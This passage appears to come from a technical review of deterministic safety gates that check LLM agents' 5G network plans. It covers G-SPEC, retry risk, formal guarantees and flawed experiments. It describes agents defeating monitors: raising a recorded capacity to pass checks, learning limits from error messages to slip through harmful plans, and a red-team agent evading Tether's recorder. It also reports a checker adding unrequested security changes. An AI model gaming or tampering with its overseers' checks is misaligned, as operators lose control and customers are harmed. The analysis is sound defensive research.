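Checking only the final state would solve this. Ahmetaj and colleagues study updates this way, applying a sequence of actions and checking whether the resulting graph passes. But a final check misses anything that goes wrong along the way. For example, if a plan stops an AMF and starts it again, the graph ends in its original state, so the check doesn't detect the interruption.

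An intermediate state needs checking only if the real network passes through it. G-SPEC executes its actions one at a time, so the network does pass through each intermediate state, and checking every step is right for that design. If a controller can apply both changes to S1 as one operation, the half-finished state exists only in the simulation, and a violation there does not affect the real network. The gate should therefore group actions that take effect together and check after each group.

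Some plans need intermediate steps that a model might omit. Suppose there is also a path A with a capacity of 100 Mbps, S1 is on path A, S2 is on path B, and the operator wants to swap them. Whichever slice moves first, one path briefly has to carry 120 Mbps, so the gate correctly rejects the move. The swap works if the plan first reduces both slices to 48 Mbps, the lowest value that the contract rule in the previous section allows. The shared path then carries 96 Mbps during the swap, and the plan restores both slices to 60 Mbps at the end. Each step passes, but both customers briefly have less bandwidth.

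### Returning the error to the model

G-SPEC's algorithm ends when the gate refuses a plan. Many other systems return the error to the model and let it try again.

In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) tested an LLM agent on a small data-centre network of switches that run SONiC, an open-source operating system. They ran 13 requests three times each with GPT-4o, and only a third of the first drafts passed a syntax checker. When a draft failed, the agent looked up the documentation relevant to the error and wrote a new draft. This corrected 87.5% of the faulty drafts within five rounds.

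Yet Lin and colleagues report that only 77% of the configurations that passed were ready to deploy. The rest had inconsistent addresses, left out a device, or lacked a rule to block traffic. The reported percentages don't exactly match 39 runs. The closest fit is 24 drafts with syntax errors, 21 of them corrected, and 30 correct configurations overall. In that case, six of the 36 that passed were wrong, or 17% instead of 23%. Either error rate is high for a system that changes a network, and they have the user confirm before deployment.

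In another experiment, the agent had the checker but no information about the current network, and it produced no correct configurations. Retries improved the syntax because the checker tested syntax, but they could not supply the missing facts about the network.

ReGeNet, the system by Zilberman and colleagues, uses a second language model as the checker. In one example, an engineer wants to add three workstations to a lab whose switch has no free ports. The first model connects them to the department's router. The second recommends an additional switch instead, which a simple syntax check would not produce.

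However, the measured benefit was small. The checker rejected about 20% of first drafts. Only 33% of the rejected drafts improved with GPT-4.1-mini, and 27% with o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. Checking raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 87.3 to 88.2 out of 100. o4-mini's average went from 87.6 to 87.4, not a significant change. Even the 0.9-point gain is uncertain, because another language model did the scoring and nobody loaded the configurations onto devices.

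Zilberman and colleagues examined 32 cases in which checking lowered the score. In ten, the checker found a real problem but recommended a bad solution. In five, it flagged something correct as an error. In six, it pushed the design towards better security than the engineer had asked for, such as by replacing a plain-text password with a hashed one. In three, the first model lost correct parts while rewriting. The remaining eight were probably due to noise in the scoring.

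Language models also tend to accept too many errors when they check other models' work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such checkers, cites one checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A SHACL rule at least makes the same decision about the same graph every time, and an engineer can correct it. But a faulty plan that the rules miss will pass on every attempt.

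### What retries do to the risk

Suppose that 79% of a model's drafts are good and pass the gate, 20% fail, and 1% are harmful but pass because no rule covers them. If the model gets n attempts and each is independent of the others, the probability that a harmful plan goes ahead is

0.01 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … + 0.2ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ) / 0.8.

Allowing five attempts instead of one raises this from 1% to 1.25%. The same factor raises the share of requests that end in a good plan from 79% to 98.7%, so retrying looks very worthwhile.

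It does not make the accepted plans safer, though. One in 80 is harmful, whether it was accepted on the first attempt or the fifth. Similarly, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a model rewrites a program until it passes a set of tests, more attempts cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong.

They also found that results are worse in practice than the simple calculation predicts, because requests differ in difficulty. Requests that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a larger share of the passing answers to hard requests are wrong.

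A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard. On easy requests, 5% of drafts fail and 0.25% are harmful but pass. On hard requests, 80% of drafts fail and 4% are harmful but pass. The averages for a first attempt are the same as before: 79% good, 20% refused and 1% harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests with each outcome.

| Attempts allowed | Equal difficulty: harmful / good / no plan | Mixed difficulty: harmful / good / no plan |
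|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 79.0 / 20.0 | 1.00 / 79.0 / 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.20 / 94.8 / 4.0 | 1.65 / 85.4 / 13.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 / 98.7 / 0.03 | 2.90 / 90.5 / 6.6 |

When requests vary in difficulty, allowing five attempts nearly triples the harm. By the fifth attempt, almost all the remaining requests are hard, and one in five of the plans that pass is harmful. Raising the limit from one attempt to two adds about ten good plans for each additional harmful one, while raising it from two to five adds only about four. An operator who weighs the risk of an outage against the few minutes an engineer needs to write a plan would probably stop at two attempts.

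In their programming tests, Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that when they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero, even though they assigned no penalty to making more attempts.

Feedback also violates the independence assumption, because a model that receives an error message revises its previous plan until the error goes away rather than drawing a new one at random. Often the revision is a real repair, so retries work better than the calculation suggests. But the model also learns from the message where the limit is.

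Suppose S2 is on path B and the gate has refused to move S1 there because "Load 120 exceeds 100 Mbps". The model could look for another path, or it could reduce both slices to 48 Mbps, which brings the load to 96 Mbps. The second plan satisfies the load rule and the contract rule, but it permanently gives two customers less than the 60 Mbps they pay for. The same reduction was a sensible temporary step during the swap, and no rule distinguishes a temporary reduction from a permanent one.

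If the model has misread the intent, each new draft will probably repeat the mistake, and the error messages will help the model find a version that passes. After a retry, it would therefore be useful to compare the accepted plan with the first draft, and to ask for approval if the accepted plan affects slices or equipment that the first draft did not.

### Correcting the plan automatically

A gate can also change a plan. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini, 2026) describes an application for O-RAN's near-real-time controller in which a language model chooses how a base station queues and limits traffic. A program checks the format of the model's answer, removes any component not on a permitted list, and clips numbers to a fixed range, such as 5 to 100 ms for the queueing-delay target. If the result is still invalid, the program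 installs a default configuration.

Between 98.6% and 100% of the policies passed, depending on the model. Triolo and colleagues do not say whether a clipped policy counts as a pass. During the test runs, the network met all the limits in the intent 82% to 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a fixed configuration. Some failures were short disturbances after a change, so not all of them reflect a bad choice. Still, a policy can pass this check and fail to do what the operator wanted.

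Clipping suits settings such as a queueing delay, where every value in the range is tolerable. It is riskier when a value far outside the range is a sign of a mistake. If a model writes 600 Mbps for S1 instead of 60, a gate that clips to 100 produces a plan that passes both the slice limit and the load rule, but S1 alone then fills path B. Refusing the plan would have exposed the extra zero. A gate that clips should do so before it simulates the plan, because the clipped values can break other rules.

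Removing single components, instead of refusing the whole plan as G-SPEC does, can change the effect of the components that remain. For example, one permitted component sorts traffic into separate queues, and another limits the rate of a queue. If the model misspells the sorting component and the program removes it, the limit could apply to the traffic it was supposed to protect.

A default configuration works well if it is always acceptable. For a plan that reroutes a slice, the natural default is to leave everything as it is. That is safe while the network is healthy, but during a fault it leaves the customer disconnected. In the system by Triolo and colleagues, by contrast, one invalid answer causes the default to replace the current configuration, which may have been working well. Keeping the current configuration seems better in that case.

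### A fixed list of options

Another way to prevent invalid plans is to let the model choose from a list. For S1, the list might contain "stay on UPF-1" and "move to UPF-2 over path B". A program could simulate each option first and offer the model only those that pass. This works for routine decisions but less well for long plans, because ten possible actions already give a thousand three-step plans.

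*Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* tested several models that can answer only with an option from a list. Each answer comes with a probability, and the system acts if that probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the question to a larger language model or applies a safe default. The researchers used labelled examples to set the threshold so that the system would act wrongly in at most 5% of decisions. This requires at least 19 examples for each type of question.

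The lists removed all formatting errors, but one model had a more serious problem. The researchers had trained it to choose the best neighbouring cell for a phone to move to. When they kept the network data and the options the same but changed the question, for example to ask which neighbour had the heaviest load, the model gave its old answer between 98% and 99.5% of the time. It was right about the heaviest load less than 1% of the time, and it was so confident that the system acted wrongly in 80% of cases.

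The model was not using the question, which is why rewording the original question had barely affected its accuracy and had made it seem robust. The confidence threshold could not reveal the problem because the model's confidence was just as high on the changed questions. Two other models acted wrongly in at most about 14% of cases for any changed question, but they were much slower. The researchers recommend that the system check each question's declared type and use a specialised model only for the types that model has been tested on.

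Passing difficult questions to a larger model helped only where that model was more accurate and had time to answer. With a one-second limit, the larger model could write 41 tokens (word fragments), but its shortest answer needed at least 45. With much longer limits, the best rule passed on about 14 of 3,645 decisions, all of the same type, and reduced the share of service violations from 6.8% to 4.4%. The management layer has enough time for this, but a second language model can make the same mistakes as the first.

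### Asking a person

In the management layer, a gate can also hand the request to an engineer. Zilberman and colleagues suggest using the checker's first refusal as the signal to do so. In their tests, first drafts that passed immediately scored higher than first drafts of the same tasks that needed correction, so a refusal is some evidence of how doubtful a request is. They recommend a review after a single failure in sensitive environments, and after several where speed matters more. They acknowledge that they have not measured how reliable the signal is.

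The engineer needs to see the original request, every draft and the rule it broke. A report that path B would carry 120 Mbps is easy to act on, because the engineer may know that S2 is about to move elsewhere or that the path's recorded capacity is out of date.

But this review covers only the plans that the gate has stopped. In the calculation above, the harmful 1% pass on the first attempt, so no engineer sees them. To have a person catch those, an operator has to require approval for certain actions, such as restarting an AMF or reducing a customer's bandwidth, even when every check passes. The network may also change while the engineer is deciding, so the gate has to check the plan again before releasing it.

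## What a passed check guarantees

The operator cares about the network, but a gate checks a graph, so a passed check guarantees something about the network only under certain assumptions. These are easiest to see when stated as a theorem.

### The guarantee as a theorem

Let N_k be the real network after k executed plans, and let F(N) be a perfectly accurate graph of everything in network N that the rules mention. G_k is the gate's own graph at that point, P is the set of rules, and sim(G, p) is the hypothetical graph after a simulation of plan p on G. The theorem needs six assumptions:

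1. The network satisfies the rules at the start: F(N_0) ⊨ P.
2. Every deliberate change to the network goes through the gate.
3. The gate's graph is accurate in everything the rules mention: G_k = F(N_k).
4. A plan has the effects that the gate simulated: F(N_{k+1}) = sim(F(N_k), p).
5. The evaluator is correct, so the gate accepts p only if sim(G_k, p) ⊨ P.
6. Nothing else, such as a fault, changes a fact that the rules mention.

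Under these assumptions, F(N_k) ⊨ P for every k. In other words, the network satisfies the rules after every plan.

The proof is by induction on the number of executed plans. Before any plan runs, the network satisfies the rules by assumption. Suppose it satisfies them after k plans. If the gate refuses the next plan, the network stays as it is. If the gate accepts plan p, then sim(G_k, p) satisfies the rules, because the evaluator is correct. Since G_k is accurate, sim(G_k, p) equals sim(F(N_k), p), which describes the state that execution produces. Nothing changes that state before the next plan, so the network satisfies the rules after k + 1 plans.

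The proof does not rely on the network having satisfied the rules before the gate accepted a plan. It does depend on the network's earlier state if the gate refuses only new violations, as the previous section suggested for networks with faults. The theorem then guarantees only that any violation present after k accepted plans was also present at the start, so an old violation can persist through any number of accepted plans.

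G-SPEC updates its graph from the simulation, so if a command silently fails, the graph becomes wrong and the theorem does not cover any later plan until a measurement corrects the graph.

### What each assumption excludes

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The rules hold at the start | A UPF is already down when the operator switches the gate on |
| Every deliberate change goes through the gate | An engineer puts both slices on path B from the command line |
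| The graph is accurate | The graph gives path B 100 Mbps, but a damaged link carries only 50 |
| Real effects match simulated ones | The controller reports success for a command that the equipment never applied |
| The evaluator is correct | The SHACL processor skips embedded queries and reports no violations |
| Nothing else intervenes | UPF-2 fails a second after the gate approves a move to it |

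The agent must not be able to break any of these assumptions. As Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a monitor has to be isolated from the program it monitors. An agent whose database tool has write access to the knowledge graph could raise the recorded capacity of path B from 100 to 200 Mbps and then move both slices there, and every check would pass. It could do this without malice, since a model that receives the message "Load 120 exceeds 100 Mbps" might conclude that the capacity figure is wrong.

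Another accepted plan can also change the network after a plan is checked but before it runs. If two agents simultaneously propose moving a 60 Mbps slice each to an empty path B, the gate may check both plans against the same graph and accept both, even though together they overload the path. The gate therefore has to finish one plan before it checks the next, or reserve the capacity as soon as it accepts a plan.

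Vijay and Ethiraj list some of these assumptions among the limitations of G-SPEC. They assume that the graph is accurate, but acknowledge a "blind interval" between a change in the network and the graph's update, during which they rely on lower-level fail-safes. They don't list changes that bypass the gate or commands whose real effects differ from the simulated ones. They do list the correctness of the rules, which the theorem doesn't assume. It guarantees that the network will satisfy the rules as written, even if those rules are wrong.

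They also write that in critical infrastructure any error probability above zero violates the safety requirements. A gate can't meet that standard either. If the graph is wrong about a relevant fact in one check out of 1,000, and these errors are independent, the chance that it is right in all of the first 1,000 checks is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Most such errors will be harmless, but the guarantee does not hold where one occurs. For the harms the rules cover, the gate is useful because the remaining errors come from data pipelines, software and access rights, which engineers know how to test, rather than from the model's choice of plan.

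### Facebook's outage in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a command run during routine maintenance caused one of the best-known network outages. According to Facebook (2021), now Meta, the command was meant only to assess the available capacity of the backbone that links the company's data centres, but it took down every connection in that backbone. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

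Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into internet addresses, withdraw their routes when they cannot reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a bad connection. When the backbone went down, they all did this, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. Engineers also lost their normal and backup access to the data centres, along with many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Some had to travel to the sites, where physical security slowed them further.

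It is unclear which assumption failed here. Communications of the ACM reports that the command, the audit tool and the bug all remain unknown, and that the company had nothing to add to its post. The tool may have evaluated its rules wrongly, as the word "bug" suggests, in which case the assumption that the evaluator is correct failed. Or it may have expected a command that assesses capacity to change nothing, and then the assumption about effects was wrong.

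In either case, the outage shows why operators of a gate have to deliberately practise recovering from the failures it makes rarer. The audit tool was meant to stop a command from taking down the entire backbone, and the command that did so also disabled the usual means of repair. Facebook had rehearsed large failures for years, which helped its engineers restart the services without causing new crashes, but it had never rehearsed the loss of the whole backbone.

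### What does not follow

A passed check does not guarantee that the plan fulfils the operator's intent, because the theorem does not refer to the intent. If the operator asks for S1's latency guarantee to be restored and the plan moves S2 instead, the plan can satisfy every rule and leave S1 as slow as before. An empty plan also passes. An operator can turn some intents into extra rules, such as one that requires the hypothetical graph to give S1 at least 60 Mbps. This is harder with latency, because the simulation would have to predict the measured delay, and adding and removing triples doesn't do that. Somebody has to measure the delay after the change, as part of the assurance phase in RFC 9315.

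The theorem also does not exclude harms that no rule describes, such as the AMF restart that GPT-4 proposed. It holds for any P, including an empty set of rules, which every plan satisfies.

Finally, the theorem concerns the network's state between plans. Because G-SPEC checks the hypothetical graph after every action, the proof can be extended to the states between actions, provided that each individual action has its simulated effect. A plan that stops halfway would then leave the network in a state that satisfies the rules, but G-SPEC loses this advantage because its execution loop continues after a failed command.

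Even the extended proof does not cover what happens within an action. S1 moves from UPF-1 to UPF-2 in a single step in the graph, but in the network several functions have to change their forwarding at slightly different times, and packets may get lost in between. The graph has no state for this interval, so no rule can apply to it.

### A gate that refuses everything

The theorem guarantees only that certain bad things never happen, which computer scientists call a safety property. A gate that refuses every plan satisfies the theorem, because a network that never changes keeps satisfying the rules. Such a gate is useless, because the operator also wants good things to happen eventually, which is a liveness property.

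Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define both terms in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They describe an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of actions. A property Q is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

¬Q(σ) ⇒ there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that ¬Q(τ) for every τ that extends σ′.

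"No AMF ever connects directly to a UPF" is a safety property, because once the link has existed, removing it does not change the past. Q is a liveness property if every finite execution has some continuation that satisfies it:

for every finite σ there is a τ that extends σ such that Q(τ).

"A slice that loses its UPF eventually gets another" is a liveness property. A monitor can never detect a violation of it, because the next action may still give the slice a new UPF, however long the slice has waited.

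Ligatti and colleagues also distinguish soundness from transparency. A sound monitor allows only executions that satisfy the property, and a transparent monitor leaves unchanged any execution that already satisfies it. A gate that rejects everything is sound but not transparent, so an evaluation has to count the good plans a gate rejects as well as the bad ones it accepts.

Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. This follows from three conditions that any policy it enforces must meet. The policy must judge each execution on its own. It must not reject an unfinished execution and then approve a longer version of it, since the program might stop before reaching the longer version. And it must let the monitor recognise any violation after finitely many steps.

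One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Likewise, after UPF-1 fails, a gate can refuse every plan that doesn't restore S1, but it can't make the agent propose one that does.

A stricter policy also enforces every weaker one, and the strictest policy forbids everything. An operator can therefore add a second gate without weakening the first, since the two together enforce both sets of rules. But each added gate may also block more good plans.

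A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose a contract requires that no slice goes without a working UPF for more than 30 seconds. This is a safety property because once an outage exceeds 30 seconds, nothing can undo the violation. A gate cannot enforce it because the outage continues while the gate refuses plans. If the only available repair breaks a minor rule, a strict gate may refuse it and let the outage violate the contract.

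A gate has one advantage over Schneider's monitors because it receives the whole plan before anything runs. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can hold actions back and release them once they form a valid sequence. For example, a gate can require that any plan that disconnects a slice also reconnects it. A monitor that checks one action at a time would have to either forbid all disconnections or allow them with no guarantee that the slice will be reconnected.

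This works only if the agent does not need the result of a held action. If the agent must see the real delay on path B before choosing the next step, the gate has to release the first step before it can check the rest. The method also has trouble with overlapping obligations. Suppose an operator requires that every UPF taken down for maintenance eventually returns, and the maintenance schedule always takes the next one down before the last is back. Each UPF returns, but they are never all up at once, so a gate that waits for a complete sequence would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce this kind of requirement only for a single resource.

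### Proving an action safe on every valid graph

Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone can prove in advance that it never violates the policy. For network changes, this would mean proving that a type of action preserves the rules, whatever the network looks like.

Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge that model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, gives stronger guarantees than their gate. They argue that model checking requires engineers to specify a model of the network by hand, while G-SPEC uses a graph that already exists. The difference in manual work is smaller than they suggest, because somebody also has to specify by hand what each of G-SPEC's actions does to the graph. Ortiz (2026), in *It's all Connected*, describes SHACL validation as model checking over one given graph. G-SPEC lacks a result that covers all other graphs.

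Ahmetaj and colleagues study this problem and call it static validation under updates. An action preserves a set of rules S if, for every graph that satisfies S and every way of filling in the action's variables, the graph still satisfies S after the action. Their method, regression, rewrites the rules so that they describe the graph before the action instead of after it.

Take the rule that every slice has at least one active UPF. In logical notation, treating "Active" as a class for brevity, it is

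Slice ⇒ ∃servedBy.Active.

The action "shut down u" removes u from the class Active. Regression therefore replaces "Active" in the rule with "Active and not u":

Slice ⇒ ∃servedBy.(Active ∧ ¬u).

Before the shutdown, every slice must have an active UPF other than u. In the example network, this holds when u is UPF-2 but not when u is UPF-1, which serves both slices. Ahmetaj and colleagues prove that checking the rewritten rule before the action always gives the same result as running the action and then checking the original rule. A gate could therefore check the rewritten rule on the current graph, without making a hypothetical copy. For some actions, such as deleting links, the rewritten rule needs an operator that standard SHACL lacks.

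"Shut down u" is safe on all networks only if every graph that satisfies the original rule also satisfies the rewritten one. A network with one slice served only by u satisfies the original rule but not the rewritten one, so the action is not safe in general.

A better procedure first links every slice on u to another UPF, w, and then shuts down u. Regression starts with the last action, which gives the same replacement as before. It then replaces "servedBy" with "servedBy or one of the new links":

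Slice ⇒ ∃(servedBy ∪ (∃servedBy.u, w)).(Active ∧ ¬u).

The pair in brackets stands for a link to w from everything that u serves. In any network that satisfies the original rule, a slice with an active UPF other than u already satisfies the rewritten rule. Any other slice has u as its only active UPF, so the procedure links it to w, and it satisfies the rewritten rule as long as w is active and is not u. With those two preconditions, the procedure preserves the rule on every valid graph of any size.

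Such a proof changes the assumptions of the theorem. The gate no longer needs an accurate record of which UPF serves which slice, because the result holds for every arrangement. It needs accurate data only for the preconditions, here the status of w. But the rule must now hold in the starting state. If a fault has already broken it, the proof does not apply, and the operator must check each plan individually again.

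The proof in this example doesn't cover load. If u serves two 60 Mbps slices and the path to w carries 100 Mbps, the procedure overloads the path even though the proof holds. The formal version of SHACL that Ahmetaj and colleagues use can count links but cannot add or compare numbers, so it can't express the load rule. Of G-SPEC's 88 rules, the 47 on topology are better candidates for this method than the 23 on resources.

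The problem is undecidable for full SHACL, so no program can answer every case correctly in finite time. Ahmetaj and colleagues identify two restricted versions that are decidable. In the larger one, rules may not use chained or repeated paths, compare the values of two paths, or forbid all properties outside a list. An engineer can often replace a chain of fixed length, such as "the status of the slice's UPF", with nested conditions, but this does not work for "reachable over any number of links".

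This version is coNEXPTIME-complete. If, in addition, rules can require only "at least one" of something and actions can add or remove only links between named elements, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which is probably easier. This more restricted version excludes a rule that requires two working UPFs and an action that moves all of a UPF's slices at once. In both versions, the worst-case running time grows exponentially or faster with the size of the input.

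Ahmetaj and colleagues built a prototype that translates the rules and actions into first-order logic and passes them to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. They tested it on randomly generated rules and actions. With 10 rules, the running time grew linearly as the number of actions increased from 1 to 200. With 20 actions, it grew exponentially as the number of rules increased from 10 to 70. The prover found no proof in 16% of cases in the first experiment and 8% in the second.

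These results are encouraging for long plans but less so for large rule sets, and G-SPEC has 88 rules, more than the test covered. An operator could prove the rules one at a time, using only the other rules that seem relevant. Any proof found this way is valid, but the operator might miss proofs that need the omitted rules. The prototype also doesn't support preconditions yet, which the procedure for moving slices off a UPF requires. In July 2026, Ortiz still described the general problem as undecidable, with some decidable fragments.

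### Proofs about every sequence of actions

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of result for coding agents. Its system runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back the command's network requests. It records what the command does, translates the record into abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, the system makes the command's effects real. Otherwise it discards them.

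The policy is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For a policy Π, a starting state S₀ and a description of bad states, Sistla and colleagues want to prove

for every finite sequence of actions a, the state exec_Π(S₀, a) is not bad.

A language model writes the proof, by induction on the length of the sequence of actions, and Lean checks it. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so it does not matter that a model wrote it. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a sequence that reaches a bad state. Lean has checked proofs of seven such results for a policy of 24 rules. One result is that if an agent starts without secret data, no sequence of allowed actions brings data labelled "secret" into its context.

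All seven results are about abstract actions, so they apply to a real computer only if Tether's translation is faithful. Sistla and colleagues call this condition the semantic contract, and it corresponds to the assumption that real effects match simulated ones. They tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. On ten tasks, that agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, partly because the recorder missed hard links (second names for the same file). After repairs, its success rate fell to 0%. The proofs about the policy don't cover the recorder, so they would have been just as valid for the early version.

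On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that were in scope and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 89% to 92% of the same attacks, depending on its settings. Tether's figures are probably optimistic, because only runs whose actions it can trace were in scope, and Sistla and colleagues refined the policy against benchmark runs. They acknowledge that no formal monitor can stop an attack that consists of bad code in a file the agent is allowed to edit, and that Tether cannot enforce liveness.

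Nobody seems to have proved comparable results for a network gate, but the approach would suit one. If a bad state is one where S1 has less than 48 Mbps, a search would quickly find that the 20% limit on each cut doesn't prevent it, because two cuts in a row are a counterexample. If the gate instead enforces the fixed minimum from the contract rule, the induction takes one line, because the gate accepts no plan that leaves S1 with less than that minimum.

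## What experiments with such checks have found

The theorem in the previous section holds even if the model proposes only bad plans. It does not establish how often models break the rules, how many good plans a gate blocks, or whether the operator's problem gets fixed. Experiments can answer these questions, but few involve networks, and the most careful ones are about airline bookings.

### G-SPEC on a simulated 5G core

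Vijay and Ethiraj tested G-SPEC on a simulated 5G core with 450 nodes, based on Open5GS, an open-source implementation of the core functions. They generated 500 faults for the agent to repair. The agent used TSLAM-4B, a telecom model with four billion parameters. They compared it with systems including GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-4.

G-SPEC repaired 94.1% of the faults without any safety violations, compared with 82.4% for the baseline. If each figure comes from 500 faults, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

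The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because G-SPEC has a different model as well as a gate. The baselines are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost three years before the paper. Current models are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would gain from the gate.

Vijay and Ethiraj work for NetoAI, the company behind TSLAM-4B, so they had an interest in the outcome. Outsiders can download the model. The paper also gives a GitHub address for the rules and a reference implementation, but a web search does not find the repository, which may not be public. Without the code, readers cannot tell whether the test used the rules as published, which contain errors.

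### What zero violations means

A system with zero violations in 500 independent runs could still have a violation rate of up to about 0.6%, the 95% upper bound. If each run had a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. At that rate, an operator whose agent carries out 200 plans a day could have about one violation a day.

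The larger problem is that the gate enforces the same rules that define a violation, so a correctly working gate scores zero on that measure with any model and any set of faults. The result is a useful test of the software, but it gives almost no information about how safe the accepted plans were.

Hong and colleagues tested rule-based guardrails at Carnegie Mellon University. They measured how often agents without guardrails broke the rules by letting the guardrails record violations without blocking anything. The researchers did not measure violations in the guarded runs, because the guardrails reject every violating call by construction.

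Vijay and Ethiraj attribute G-SPEC's "100% precision" to a closed set of known constraints and expect new kinds of failure to lower it. But if precision means the share of refusals that were justified, a failure that no rule covers would not lower it, because the gate would not refuse that plan. The paper uses "false negative" both for accepting a bad plan and for rejecting a good one, so it is hard to tell which error the 100% excludes.

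### An ablation that contradicts the result

In an ablation study, Vijay and Ethiraj removed parts of G-SPEC one at a time to find out which ones matter. The violation rate was 2.1% without the telecom model but with the graph check and the SHACL rules both on.

This should be impossible if a violation means an executed plan that breaks one of the gate's rules, because the gate stops such plans whichever model writes them. Perhaps the row counts attempts that the gate blocked. The full system's zero would then mean that the telecom model never attempted a violation, but the paper describes the gate catching one of its plans. Or the count may include harms that the rules don't cover, in which case the gate let some through.

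The row also has the same values as the one for the fine-tuned GPT-4, which had no gate. It may be the same result under a second label. If it is a separate measurement, it undermines the paper's claim that a moderate model with a gate is safer than a fine-tuned model alone.

Vijay and Ethiraj credit the graph check with 68% of the safety gain, the SHACL rules with 24% and the telecom model with 8%. These shares do not follow from the ablation table. In general, an ablation cannot divide the credit when the parts overlap. Suppose a model writes 100 bad plans, of which 60 name a missing element and also break a rule, 20 only name a missing element, and 20 only break a rule. Removing only the graph check or only the rules lets 20 through, but removing both lets all 100 through. Either one would catch the other 60, so those cannot be credited to one alone.

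Their conclusion that graphs matter more than fine-tuning may still be right, but the 68% is not evidence for it.

### Other numbers that do not fit

With 500 faults, every success rate must be a multiple of 0.2%. A rate of 94.1% would mean 470.5 repaired faults, and 2.1% would mean 10.5 violations. Averaging over repeated runs or leaving out some of the faults could produce such figures.

The paper also reports a Mann-Whitney U of 18,420. This statistic compares two groups by forming every possible pair with one outcome from each group. It counts the pairs in which the first group's outcome is higher, plus half of the ties. Two groups of 500 form 250,000 pairs. When every outcome is either success or failure, most pairs are ties, and the smaller of the two possible values of U is

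U = 125,000 × (1 − d),

where d is the difference between the two success rates. Differences of 7 to 12 percentage points give values between about 110,000 and 116,000. A U of 18,420 would require a difference of 85 points. The figure may belong to some other quantity, such as repair time.

The measurements of speed have a similar problem, though a harmless one. Vijay and Ethiraj timed the check on synthetic networks of up to 100,000 nodes and fitted the formula

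L = 142 × (k / 12)^1.2,

where L is the time in milliseconds and k is the number of nodes in the part of the graph that G-SPEC extracts for the check. The table compares the formula with their measurements.

| Nodes in the network | Extracted nodes (k) | Measured time (ms) | Formula (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 12 | 142 | 142 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 196 | 444 |
| 50,000 | 42 | 268 | 639 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 314 | 749 |

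The formula predicts more than twice the measured time in every row but the first. An exponent of about 0.57 fits the first and last rows but is still too high for the two in between. The check's running time therefore grows more slowly with k than the abstract's O(k^1.2) suggests, and a third of a second is fast enough for the management layer.

The extracted part quadruples in size between the smallest and the largest network, although Vijay and Ethiraj call its size constant. Checking a load rule for a busy path may require many more than 48 nodes, and the experiment does not show how long that would take.

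### Radio networks and a separate measure of safety

SHIELD-RIC, a 2026 design by Dong, applies a similar idea to radio networks that repair themselves. A language model proposes recovery actions, and a deterministic filter checks each one against a fixed set of conditions. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) reports that SHIELD-RIC's simulations also had no violations in any scenario, but that the filter reduced the share of packets the network delivered. It does not give the size of the loss. Some loss is to be expected, because the fault remains whenever the filter rejects a repair and the model has no alternative to propose.

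Liu and colleagues point out that this zero also means only that the actions met the filter's own conditions. In their own simulations, they judged safety separately by having the simulator label the outcome safe or unsafe after each time step, using information about capacity, service guarantees and slice isolation that was not available to the gates.

One research team built simplified versions of several published gates, tried each with a range of settings, and kept only the settings that were unsafe in at most 5% of time steps. On the task of saving energy by putting cells to sleep or reducing their power, no setting of the SHIELD-RIC version met this limit. This is some evidence that a fixed set of conditions can miss a good deal of harm, but the team was testing its own imitation of a competitor's design, and the original might do better.

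On the energy task, a simpler gate that checks each action against a safety margin outscored the paper's own gate, 3.86 to 3.15, with the same share of unsafe steps (0.97%).

On the second task, protecting the service guarantees of slices, the best results came from two gates that let through only 68 and 158 actions in 15.6 million steps. They met the guarantees 85.59% of the time, compared with 85.14% for the SHIELD-RIC version, which acted in 19.4% of steps. A gate that lets almost nothing through can therefore look both safe and effective if the network mostly runs well without help. An experiment needs to report how often the agent acted and include enough faults that doing nothing would worsen the results.

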